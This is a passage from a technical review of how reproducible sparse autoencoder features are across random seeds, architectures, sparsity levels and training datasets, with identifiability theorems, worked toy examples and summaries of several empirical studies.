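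To test whether the 657 contained new information, Leask and colleagues added features from the larger SAE to the smaller one, one at a time, and checked whether the reconstruction improved, a technique they call stitching. Features with a maximum similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, while those above it tended to increase the error because the smaller SAE already represented that information, so the combined SAE counted it twice. For example, the larger SAE had a feature for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest neighbors in the smaller one had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstruction was noticeably worse on text that activated this feature.

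So the smaller SAEs were incomplete. This fits with Peng and colleagues' finding that features persist, because a wider dictionary can keep the old features and add new ones. The disagreement is over whether the features of a wide dictionary are basic units or compounds.

Leask and colleagues argue that many SAE features are compounds of simpler ones. They treated the 49,152 decoder vectors of one SAE as data and trained a second SAE, with 2,304 features, on them. This "meta-SAE" describes each decoder vector as a combination of about four simpler directions. For example, it broke a feature for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. A language model given descriptions of a feature's directions picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The simpler directions also resembled features of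 an ordinary SAE of about the same size. However, the meta-SAE captured only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder vectors, so it missed much of what makes each feature distinct.

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs learn compounds ("molecules"), but expect these to break up into basic units once the dictionary is wide enough and $k$ is large enough. In their example, one feature at width 512 was active on almost all words starting with the letter "a". At width 2,048, separate features covered the words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general feature was active on only 24 to 39 percent of them. At width 131,072, a general feature was again active on 93 to 98 percent of these words, and each pair of letters also had its own feature. The general feature's activity did not dip when the smaller SAEs had the same $k$ as the largest ones, so too few active features may have caused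 more of the splitting than too little width.

This example doesn't settle the question, because Peng and colleagues used the features of their widest dictionary as stand-ins for the basic units. Training a meta-SAE on that dictionary could test whether those features break down further. The two groups also studied different kinds of model with different SAE designs. A ReLU SAE can lower its penalty by learning compound features, because fewer features are then active, whereas the TopK training objective doesn't favor using fewer than $k$.

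### Sparsity level and architecture

Gerasimov and colleagues compared five architectures, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of variance in the original activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Architecture | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
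| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Among the TopK SAEs, a higher $k$ improves reconstruction but lowers agreement, possibly because a lower $k$ leaves fewer equally good ways to divide up the activations. Paulo and Belrose found the same effect in Pythia 160M, and Lim and colleagues found a much steeper drop at $k = 256$. Peng and colleagues found that, at width 4,096, SAEs with $k = 32$ and $k = 128$ shared 72 percent of their features, compared with 87 percent for two seeds at $k = 32$. The match rate between SAEs with different sparsity levels can therefore be well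 below the same-data baseline even when they are trained on the same text.

ReLU SAEs agree best, but they reconstruct worst at a given sparsity level. With about 62 active features, a ReLU SAE leaves 16.7 percent of the variance unexplained, while a TopK SAE with 64 leaves 10.8 percent. Poor reconstruction can't be the whole reason for the agreement, because a ReLU SAE with 91 active features and a TopK SAE with 32 explain almost the same share of the variance, yet 0.6 percent of features are unstable in the first and 5.3 percent in the second. However, the ReLU SAE in that comparison uses nearly three times as many active features.

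When many features are active, JumpReLU gives a better compromise between reconstruction and stability. With 93 active features, it matches the explained variance of the TopK SAE with 80 and has about a third as many unstable features. HierarchicalTopK, which trains a single dictionary to work at several sparsity levels, is also more stable but reconstructs slightly less accurately. TopK and BatchTopK give nearly identical results, so it hardly matters whether the limit on active features applies to each token or to a whole batch.

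Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK makes training more sensitive to the seed because its output jumps when one feature displaces another from the top $k$. They also use architecture to explain why their results differ from earlier work on GPT-2, including the end-to-end study by Braun and colleagues, which they cite for match rates above 90 percent. The earlier SAEs used ReLU and were smaller, and both differences tend to raise agreement.

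### The amount of data

Two runs can draw on the same source of text but see different amounts of it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that met the strict rule rose steadily with the size of the sample:

| Training vectors | BatchTopK | ReLU |
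|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes. A small SAE training run can therefore reconstruct activations well enough while most of its features are still far from what longer training would produce. If we compared a dictionary trained on a small specialized dataset with one trained on a large general one, a low match rate might reflect the difference in the datasets' size rather than their content.

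The effects of data and training length may not be fully separate. According to the paper, the number of training steps was the same for every sample size. This seems inconsistent with its description of using each vector only once, in batches of 2,048, since 5 million vectors would fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million would fill about 244,000. If the smaller samples were trained for fewer steps, that could account for some of the difference.

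The SAEs also seem to have shared a seed. The paper describes three matched pairs of ReLU features, and in two of them both features have the same index, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights. In one of these pairs, the average similarity is below 0.2, so the match may reflect the shared starting weights rather than a feature that both SAEs learned. Shared starting weights could also explain why, at 5 million vectors, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 67 percent of the BatchTopK features, although only 2.2 percent had similarities above 0.7. With different seeds, all of these rates would probably be lower.

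### Training for agreement

Several training methods raise agreement between seeds, but agreement alone doesn't show that the features are correct. Runs with the same seed and data would agree perfectly, and we would learn nothing about the network. Any constraint that leaves an SAE fewer options can also push all runs toward the same wrong answer. Jedryszek and Crook's weight penalty is one such constraint, and Gerasimov and colleagues review others that tie features to typical training examples or impose an order on them. They also tried giving errors in low-variance directions more weight in the loss, which reduced instability but made reconstruction much worse. Their most successful method collects the features of several runs, removes near-duplicates, and starts a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappear most often. After brief further training, this SAE reconstructed activations about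 as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. An SAE built from the features that reappear least often did worse than one started from random weights and given the same brief training. This is better evidence than agreement alone because it shows that the reproducible features are also the useful ones. But during the further training, some of the selected features drifted toward directions that reappear less often, which suggests that the best reconstruction needs some features that other runs would not find.

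## Why the training data should affect which features are found

An SAE can learn only from the activation vectors in its training set. SAEs trained on different datasets could therefore learn different dictionaries, even if the network builds all its activations from one fixed set of features. To predict when this should happen, we first need to know what a set of vectors must contain to determine the features that produced it.

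### What makes a dictionary recoverable

Suppose that every activation vector is an exact sum of features, $x = Az$, where the columns of $A$ are the feature directions and $z$ lists the activations. With no limit on the number of active features, the vectors alone can't determine $A$. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$Az = (AR^{-1})(Rz)$$

so the directions in $AR^{-1}$ fit the data just as well. Sparsity removes most of this freedom, because $Rz$ usually has many more nonzero entries than $z$. The only matrices that never add nonzero entries are those that reorder or rescale the features.

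Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that sparsity can be enough to identify the original features. Suppose the data come from $m$ features, with at most $k$ active on each input, and include enough examples of every possible set of $k$ features. Suppose also that two different sparse lists of activations never produce the same vector (the spark condition). Then any dictionary of $m$ features that reconstructs all the data exactly, with at most $k$ active on each input, must contain the original features, up to order and scale.

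The case $k = 1$ shows why. Each vector is a multiple of a single direction, so the data lie on $m$ lines through the origin. A second dictionary needs a feature on every line, so if it has only $m$ features, it has exactly one on each line. For larger $k$, each set of $k$ features spans a $k$-dimensional subspace. With enough examples of each set, the second dictionary must have $k$ features that span the same subspace. The intersections of these subspaces identify the individual features. For example, the plane spanned by features 1 and 2 meets the plane spanned by features 1 and 3 only along the line of feature 1.

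This argument doesn't need the data to contain every set of $k$ features. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, require only that the sets containing a given feature have no other feature in common. If nine features are arranged in a three-by-three grid, for example, the six sets formed by its rows and columns can replace all 84 possible sets of three, because each feature's row and column share only that feature. They also allow for small reconstruction errors, which move the recovered features by an amount at most proportional to the error.

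### Which assumptions real training fails

The spark condition is the easiest to accept. Almost every choice of directions satisfies it if the layer has at least $2k$ dimensions, and GPT-2's 768 are more than enough for $k = 64$. It can still fail for particular features, such as the twenty that Gerasimov and colleagues put in a single plane in their synthetic model, because any direction in a plane is a combination of two others.

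*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features that point in opposite directions. Activations of 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same sum as activations of 0.2 and 0, and the SAE encodes the sum as 0.2 and 0. In the paper's model, SAEs generally recover the true activations only when features are so sparse that almost every input has at most one active feature.

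The other assumptions fail more clearly. Real SAEs don't reconstruct their inputs exactly, and nobody knows how many features the network has or how many are active on a given input. The data also can't contain every set of features. A dictionary of width 16,384 with $k = 64$ has about $4 \times 10^{180}$ possible sets of 64 features, and the version of the theorem for randomly drawn data assumes 65 examples of each. That many examples are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer cite experiments in which much less data was enough. But most combinations of concepts never occur in any text, so real data could lack the sets needed to separate some features.

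Finally, the theorem describes dictionaries that reconstruct the data, but it does not show that training will find one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training succeeds, though only for data that follow the paper's statistical model and for an algorithm that adjusts each feature's bias to control how often it activates.

Song and colleagues argue that TopK SAEs come close to meeting the theorem's conditions because they fix the sparsity level and are trained only to reduce reconstruction error. In a small test, they generated 50,000 vectors from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. There are only 560 possible sets of three, so each appeared about 89 times. TopK SAEs with the correct width and sparsity level scored 0.97 for similarity to the true features, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. This shows that training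 can recover the true features when the conditions hold, but the test is much simpler than a language model.

### Two concepts and two corpora

Peng and colleagues imagine someone with a very small vocabulary who looks out of the same window every day at a tree beside a sidewalk. This person might coin the word "sidewalktree", which works until they need to describe a tree on its own.

Suppose the tree direction is $(1, 0)$ and the sidewalk direction is $(0, 1)$. In the first corpus, the two concepts always occur together and equally strongly, so every activation vector is a multiple of $(1, 1)$. One merged feature with direction $(0.71, 0.71)$ reconstructs all of them. The two true features also reconstruct them, as does the pair $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. No method can tell from this corpus which pair is correct, because the vectors would be identical either way. A method that favors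 sparsity would choose the merged feature, because it needs only one activation per input.

In the second corpus, trees and sidewalks also occur separately:

| Input | Vector | Tree and sidewalk features | Merged feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$, exact | $(1, 1)$, exact |
| Tree only | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$, exact | $(0.5, 0.5)$, squared error 0.5 |
| Sidewalk only | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$, exact | $(0.5, 0.5)$, squared error 0.5 |

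With an added "no sidewalk" feature with direction $(0, -1)$, the merged dictionary could describe a lone tree, but it would use two active features where the true dictionary uses one, and it still couldn't describe a lone sidewalk. Training on the second corpus therefore favors the true features, although the network represents trees and sidewalks the same way in both corpora.

Even when concepts do occur separately, an SAE can mix them if its sparsity level is too low. Suppose it has two features but can use only one per input. Half of the inputs contain both concepts, a quarter contain only a tree, and a quarter contain only a sidewalk. With the true directions, the SAE misses one concept whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.50. If it keeps one feature at $(0, 1)$ and turns the other to about $(0.79, 0.62)$, the error falls to 0.11, the minimum possible. If only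 a fifth of the inputs contain both concepts and the rest are split equally, the best direction for the turned feature is about $(0.92, 0.38)$. The best direction therefore depends on how often the concepts occur together.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found the same effect in trained SAEs. Their model had five known features, with two active on average. One feature, A, tended to occur with each of the other four. They started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active features on average. During training, the SAE's directions for the other four features each gained a positive component of A. When they changed only the correlations, so that A tended to be absent when the others were present, the component became negative.

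In a larger model with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE with the correct sparsity level learned all 50. When only five features could be active at once, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Training for accurate reconstruction therefore pushes an overly sparse SAE away from the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active features. If so, this kind of mixing should be widespread.

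### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues also study dictionaries that are too narrow to hold every feature. As in their uniqueness theorem, they assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed set of $M$, with nonnegative activations. They also assume that the feature directions satisfy a stronger form of the spark condition, which ensures that sparse sums with clearly different activations are clearly different vectors.

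The training data must be regular, meaning that they satisfy two conditions. First, whenever one feature is active, any other feature must be absent with at least some fixed probability $\rho > 0$. The first tree-and-sidewalk corpus fails this condition because a tree never appears without a sidewalk. Nested concepts such as dogs and animals also fail it, and a separate theorem covers their activations but not their directions. Second, the strengths of the active features must vary enough to cover the whole range of possible combinations. To simplify the proof, Peng and colleagues also assume that exactly $K$ features are active on every input.

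Let $p_i$ be the prevalence of feature $i$, and number the features from most to least prevalent. For a dictionary of width $m$, the tail mass is the total prevalence of the features that would be left out if it contained the $m$ most prevalent ones:

$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

Consider any dictionary of width $m$ that uses at most $K$ features per input and whose average error is within a constant factor $C_0$ of the lowest possible. The theorem guarantees that it recovers feature $i$ whenever

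$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

A true feature is recovered if some learned feature has a cosine similarity with it above a chosen threshold $\eta < 1$ and is active on nearly the same inputs. The constant $C$ depends on $\eta$, $K$, $C_0$ and how regular the data are, but not on $m$ or $M$.

The proof begins with an upper limit on the error. A dictionary of the $m$ most prevalent features has an average squared error of at most $K\,T(m)$, because it misses only the features in the tail. The trained dictionary's error $E$ is therefore at most $C_0 K\,T(m)$. Inputs that contain feature $i$ make up a share $p_i$ of the data, so their average error is at most

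$$\frac{E}{p_i} \le \frac{C_0 K\,T(m)}{p_i} \le \frac{C_0 K}{C}$$

If $C$ is large, the dictionary must reconstruct most of these inputs well.

The next and hardest step is to find a group of learned features that matches a set of $K$ true features whose inputs the dictionary reconstructs well. The dictionary might reconstruct these inputs by using different learned features in different parts of the true features' subspace, in which case no single group would match. But the condition on the directions means that nearby inputs must have similar activations. Peng and colleagues use this to find a small region where the same $K$ learned features are active throughout. Since those features reconstruct a whole $K$-dimensional region, they must span nearly the same subspace as the true ones.

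Regularity then isolates feature $i$. For every other feature $j$, enough inputs contain $i$ without $j$ that the dictionary must reconstruct some of them well. The subspaces spanned by these inputs' features have only the direction of feature $i$ in common, so the matching learned subspaces must also meet in a single direction, which belongs to one learned feature. Peng and colleagues provide a computer-checked version of the proof.

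The guarantee is weak in practice. If the prevalence of the $r$-th most common feature falls as $r^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the number of guaranteed features grows as $m^{1 - 1/\alpha}$, where $m$ is the dictionary's width. For $\alpha = 2$, this number is proportional to the square root of the width, so it is 128 times an unknown constant for a dictionary of 16,384 features. In simulations with known features, SAEs recovered many more than the theorem guarantees. One reason may be that the theorem applies to every dictionary with a low enough error, including worse ones than training usually finds.

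The theorem doesn't depend on the starting weights, so it also applies to two dictionaries trained on the same data with different seeds. Both must contain the guaranteed features, and only the others can differ. In SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia 160M, features that were active more often did agree more closely between seeds. The average similarity of matched pairs was 0.51 for the rarest features, which were active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most frequent.

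### What two datasets should share

If one dictionary is trained on each of two datasets, and a true feature passes the prevalence condition in both, each dictionary has a learned feature close to it. The two learned features are therefore close to each other. If both have a similarity of at least 0.922 with the true feature, each is within 22.8 degrees of it. They are then at most 45.6 degrees apart, so their similarity is at least 0.7. Different true features have different learned counterparts, so these pairs form a one-to-one matching.

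Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the sets of features that the theorem guarantees for the two datasets at $\eta = 0.922$. The corollary is

$$\text{number of matches at } 0.7 \;\ge\; |G_1 \cap G_2|$$

Both dictionaries should therefore share the features that are prevalent in both datasets, a prediction that Peng and colleagues tested on real SAEs.

Here is an invented example with ten features, two of which are active on every input:

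| Feature | Prevalence in newspapers | Prevalence in a programming forum |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Dates | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Quotations | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Place names | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Politics | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Sports | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Questions | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| File paths | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Code | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Error messages | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Suppose a dictionary of width five learns exactly the five most prevalent features in its training text. The newspaper dictionary contains numbers, dates, quotations, place names and politics. The forum dictionary contains code, questions, numbers, error messages and dates. The two dictionaries share numbers and dates, so the match rate is 40 percent. Quotations appear in 6 percent of forum inputs, but the forum dictionary lacks them because five other features are more prevalent. At width seven, the dictionaries would also share quotations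 and questions, for a match rate of 57 percent, and at width ten they would be identical.

This example is an idealization because the theorem does not guarantee all of the top five features, and the constant $C$ is unknown for real SAEs. The tail mass is 0.25 in both datasets. If $C$ were 1, the theorem would guarantee all five newspaper features but not dates in the forum, so numbers would be the only feature guaranteed to match. If $C$ were 1.5, the two guaranteed sets would share no features.

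Trained SAEs don't have such a sharp cutoff either. Song and colleagues created artificial data from ten groups of 80 features, with the $i$-th group appearing in proportion to $1/i$, and trained SAEs of width 80. Each group's share of the dictionary was roughly proportional to its frequency to the power of 1.4. By this formula, the most common group gets about 38 learned features and the rarest gets one or two. A topic twice as common as another would get about 2.6 times as many features, so a moderate change in the mix of topics could noticeably change the dictionary.

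### Three explanations for a low match rate

If dictionaries trained on two datasets share few features, the network might have one underlying set of features, with different ones common in each dataset. In that case, the unmatched features should be rare in at least one of the datasets. Dictionaries trained on the same dataset with different seeds should also agree on its most common features, and wider dictionaries should share more features.

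The texts might instead have caused the SAEs to merge different concepts. SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds could then agree well, because the same merger reduces the loss in both runs, while dictionaries from different texts agree less. The unmatched features should be mixtures of features in the other dictionary. A merger of two perpendicular features in equal proportions has a similarity of 0.71 with each, which just passes the usual threshold of 0.7. A merger of three has a similarity of 0.58 with each and fails. Some mergers can therefore count as matches and others as missing features.

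Peng and colleagues found what looks like a merged feature in an SAE of width 4,096. It responded to the word "transform", the Transformers film franchise and electrical transformers. A combination of 17 features from their widest dictionary reproduced its direction with a cosine similarity of 0.975. In that combination, a feature for the word itself had the largest coefficient, 0.68, and a feature for the film franchise had a coefficient of 0.20.

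The third possibility is that the network has no unique set of features, because many dictionaries describe its activations equally well. Changing the seed can then change the dictionary as much as changing the training text does, so the match rate should be low even when only the seed changes. The unmatched features might still span similar subspaces, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for different seeds.

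| Explanation | Same text, different seeds | Different texts | Features without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set, different prevalences | High for prevalent features | Lower if different features are prevalent | Rare in at least one text |
| Concepts merged by co-occurrence | Can be high | Lower if concepts occur together differently | Mixtures of features in the other dictionary |
| No unique set | Low | About as low | Other divisions of a similar subspace |

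A match rate of 40 percent between dictionaries trained on two texts fits any of these rows. In the newspaper and forum example, it comes entirely from prevalence. Merging could produce the same figure if 60 percent of each dictionary were mixtures that the other text didn't favor. It could also be the usual level of agreement between two seeds, with no contribution from the text. More than one explanation can apply to a single dictionary, because prevalent features can match well while correlated ones merge and others have no unique direction.

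## What happens when dictionaries are trained on different datasets

According to the recovery principle, SAEs trained on different datasets should share the features that are prevalent in both. Peng and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on different texts and matching their features. Most other work on training data measures how well an SAE trained on one kind of text reconstructs another. Reconstruction is easier to measure than feature overlap, but two dictionaries can reconstruct each other's text well while sharing few features.

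### Five mixtures of text

The two embedding models were Google's gemini-embedding-2 (Gemini for short) and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b (Nemotron). The text came from 13 datasets, most of which consist of questions and answers. Peng and colleagues embedded each question and each answer separately and combined the datasets into five mixtures:

| Mixture | Embeddings | Largest datasets |
|---|---|---|
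| Full | 89.8 million | MIRACL (31%), PAQ (22%), FEVER (12%) |
| Wikipedia | 42.2 million | PAQ (47%), FEVER (26%), HotpotQA (25%) |
| Non-Wikipedia | 20.1 million | MS MARCO (47%), GooAQ (30%), WebInstructSub (23%) |
| Random 1 | 37.3 million | PAQ (54%), FEVER (30%), GooAQ (16%) |
| Random 2 | 24.9 million | HotpotQA (42%), MS MARCO (38%), WebInstructSub (19%) |

PAQ, FEVER and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia. MS MARCO and GooAQ contain search engine questions, and WebInstructSub contains exercises and solutions from the web. MIRACL, a multilingual dataset, appears only in the full mixture. The four smaller mixtures have six datasets each, but three datasets supply almost all the text in each mixture.

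For each mixture and each model, Peng and colleagues trained one TopK SAE with 16,384 features and $k = 64$. Every run lasted a million steps and processed about 2 billion vectors, counting repeats. That amounted to about 49 passes through the Wikipedia mixture and about 102 through the smaller non-Wikipedia mixture.

At the usual threshold of 0.7, pairs of SAEs for the same model shared 26 to 59 percent of their features when matched by direction, or roughly 4,300 to 9,700 of the 16,384. When matched by activation, they shared 22 to 49 percent for Gemini and 29 to 61 percent for Nemotron. NVIDIA had fine-tuned Nemotron on these same datasets, which might have made its features easier to recover, but two models are too few to tell.

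Thousands of features therefore have a close counterpart in an SAE trained on a different mixture, far more than chance would produce.

### How different are the mixtures?

Five mixtures make ten pairs, but only two pairs have no text in common: Wikipedia and non-Wikipedia, and the two random mixtures. The full mixture contains all the text in the other four. The first random mixture and the Wikipedia mixture share 31.3 million embeddings, which is 84 percent of the random mixture and 74 percent of the Wikipedia mixture. A high match rate for that pair would be weak evidence that features persist when the data changes, because most of the data is the same.

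For the random split, Peng and colleagues randomly assigned whole datasets, rather than individual texts, to the two halves. With only 12 datasets of very different sizes, the halves can easily end up different. About 84 percent of the first half comes from datasets that use Wikipedia, compared with 44 percent of the second. The random split therefore also compares different kinds of text, though the contrast is milder than in the Wikipedia split.

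Splitting the individual texts at random would have given two halves with the same distribution. SAEs trained on these halves would have differed only in their seeds and training examples, so their match rate could have served as a same-data baseline.

Peng and colleagues report no such baseline at width 16,384, and no second seed for any of the five mixtures at that width. Their nearest baselines, for Gemini SAEs trained on the full mixture, are 87.0 percent at width 4,096 and 54.5 percent at width 32,768. The baseline at 16,384 is probably between these, so a match rate of 59 percent could be close to what a new seed alone would produce. A match rate of 26 percent is less than half of even the lower baseline, so the change of text probably matters for some pairs, but we can't say how much of the disagreement it causes.

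### The comparison with principal components

Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) as their baseline instead of a second seed. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to the first, and so on until there are as many directions as dimensions. They ran PCA on each mixture and matched the components by absolute cosine similarity. At most 15 percent of the components matched, and the median was 1 percent, or about 30 to 40 components.

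PCA's components changed almost completely from one mixture to another, so the mixtures are not so alike that any method would find the same directions in all of them. The agreement between SAEs must therefore depend partly on something that SAEs do and PCA doesn't, such as optimizing for sparsity.

However, PCA is an easy baseline to beat. When several components have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can mix them, so that the new components span the same space as the old ones without matching any of them. This is most likely among the many components with little variance, and the match rate counts each of them as much as a leading component. The leading components might span similar subspaces in two mixtures even if few of them match individually.

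PCA also has no random starting point. Running it twice on the same data gives the same components, so its same-data baseline is 100 percent, and the whole drop to 1 percent comes from the change in data. For the SAEs, some of the disagreement comes from the seed. Comparing the SAEs' 26 to 59 percent with PCA's 1 percent therefore shows that SAE features are less sensitive to the data than principal components are, but not how sensitive they are.

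K-means would be a closer baseline. It sorts the vectors into clusters and represents each vector by the center of its cluster. The result is a dictionary with one active feature per input, so it is sparse but can't combine features. Peng and colleagues ran k-means on the full mixture to compare the frequency of its clusters with that of SAE features. Running it on the other mixtures would help show whether the agreement between SAEs comes from sparsity alone or from describing an input as a sum of several features.

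### Do prevalent features match more often?

The recovery principle also predicts which features should match. Peng and colleagues tested this on the two pairs of mixtures with no text in common. For each feature of one SAE, they measured its prevalence in both mixtures and took the smaller value. They counted a feature as present only if its activation exceeded the median of all positive activations in its SAE, which excludes many weak activations. Because they measured the same feature on both mixtures, they could include features without a partner in the other SAE.

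They summarized the result with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen matched feature has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmatched one. The score here is the smaller prevalence. Suppose three matched features have scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 percent, and two unmatched ones have 0.4 and 0.1 percent. There are six ways to pick one of each, and the matched feature has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 means the score doesn't help tell the two groups apart, and an AUC of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

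The eight AUCs (two models, two pairs of mixtures and two directions of comparison) ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 for Gemini and from 0.84 to 0.93 for Nemotron. They were still between 0.83 and 0.92 after excluding features that were never strongly active in one of the mixtures. Those features could have inflated the AUCs because they are easy to recognize as unlikely matches.

So prevalence in both mixtures predicts matching well, consistent with the theory. But it would probably do so even if the data had stayed the same, because common features also match better between seeds. Prevalence also predicted which features persist in wider dictionaries trained on the same text, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.82 at this width, not far below those for different texts.

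A sharper test would use only features that are common in one mixture and rare in the other. According to the recovery principle, such a feature should reappear in another SAE trained on the first mixture but need not appear in one trained on the second. Using the smaller of a feature's two prevalences groups these features with those that are rare in both mixtures, so the AUC can't distinguish the effect of the second mixture from the fact that rare features generally match badly.

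### Web text and chat

An earlier experiment shows the practical effect a missing feature can have. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on the Pile, which is mostly web text and other documents, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both were ReLU SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. They also put the Pile text into the model's chat format so that both SAEs would see the same formatting.

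They tested each SAE on both kinds of text:

| Trained on | Tested on | Active features | Explained variance | Increase in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |

The last column shows how much the language model's next-token prediction loss increases when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Each SAE did better on the kind of text it was trained on, explaining more variance with fewer features. The differences in explained variance were only about six percentage points, but the increases in loss sometimes differed much more. On web text, the chat-trained SAE increased the loss more than twice as much as the web-trained one.

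Kissane and colleagues then looked at a direction already known to be important to the model's behavior, the "refusal direction", which earlier research had found separates requests that chat models refuse from those they answer. They calculated it by averaging the activations at the end of 64 harmful requests and subtracting the average for 64 harmless ones. For each SAE, they took the features whose average activations differed most between the two sets of requests and found the weighted sum of their decoder vectors that came closest to the refusal direction.

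A single feature from the chat-trained SAE came closer to the refusal direction than 32 features from the web-trained one. It was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. The web-trained SAE's most similar feature seemed to respond to mentions of harm more generally, often on words such as "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suggest that text about harm is common on the web while harmful instructions to an assistant are rare, so an SAE with about 32,000 features would not learn a feature for them. This fits the recovery principle, though they didn't measure how common either concept was.

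Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE on each dataset for the main comparison, which they list as a limitation. A different seed might have given the web-trained SAE a better refusal feature. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because two other SAEs also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web-trained SAE did. One was trained on only the users' side of the conversations, about 100 million tokens. The other was trained on chat text, but with activations from the base model, before it was trained as a chatbot. For this direction, the choice of text therefore seems to have mattered more than whether the activations came from the chat model or the base model. The researchers didn't match the features of the two dictionaries, so we don't know how many features they shared overall.

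### SAEs for a single domain

If an SAE has capacity only for what is common in its training text, one trained on a narrow subject should describe that subject in more detail. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this in *Resurrecting the Salmon* by training JumpReLU SAEs on two Gemma 2 models, using 195,000 medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). On medical text, these SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on a broad range of text.

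The features also looked different. Examples for the medical SAE included features for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the inner ear. Examples for Gemma Scope on the same kind of text included features for the word "often", for "a" and "an", and for forms of the verb "get". A linear function of the activations could also predict much of Gemma Scope's reconstruction error, which suggests that its dictionary lacked directions that an SAE could have learned. The medical SAEs' errors were smaller and less predictable.

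However, the two sets of SAEs differed in more than subject matter, since they came from different teams and learned from very different amounts of text. The widest medical SAE had over a million features and about 7.5 billion weights but only 49 million training tokens, so it might partly have memorized the questions in its dataset. A test on medical text from other sources would show how much of the advantage carries over. O'Neill and colleagues also used the Hungarian algorithm to match Gemma Scope's features to their own. Features with a close match in decoder direction usually had one in encoder direction too, but the paper gives no match rate.

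Even a single source of text can give different training distributions, depending on which activations are used to train the SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares random samples with samples chosen for variety by repeatedly adding the vector farthest from those already chosen. For Gemma 2 2B, the vectors in the varied sample of 5 million were 29 percent longer on average than those in the full stream of activations. SAEs trained on varied samples reconstructed activations less accurately than SAEs trained on random samples of the same size, but their features had better automatic explanations in 79 percent of comparisons. The best sample for reconstruction may therefore not be the best for finding features that people can describe.

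### Adding features for a new domain

We can extend an existing SAE to a new domain instead of training a new one. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) began with an SAE for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on mostly English educational web pages. They froze it and ran it on text from a new domain. Then they trained a second SAE, with only 1,024 features, to reconstruct what the first one had missed. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two SAEs' outputs.

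For comparison, they also continued to train all the weights of the original SAE on the new domain, which is called fine-tuning. This table shows the explained variance, as a fraction, for each method:

| New domain | Original SAE | With added features | Fine-tuned SAE | Fine-tuned SAE on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.837 | 0.448 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.829 | 0.517 |
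| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.850 | 0.515 |

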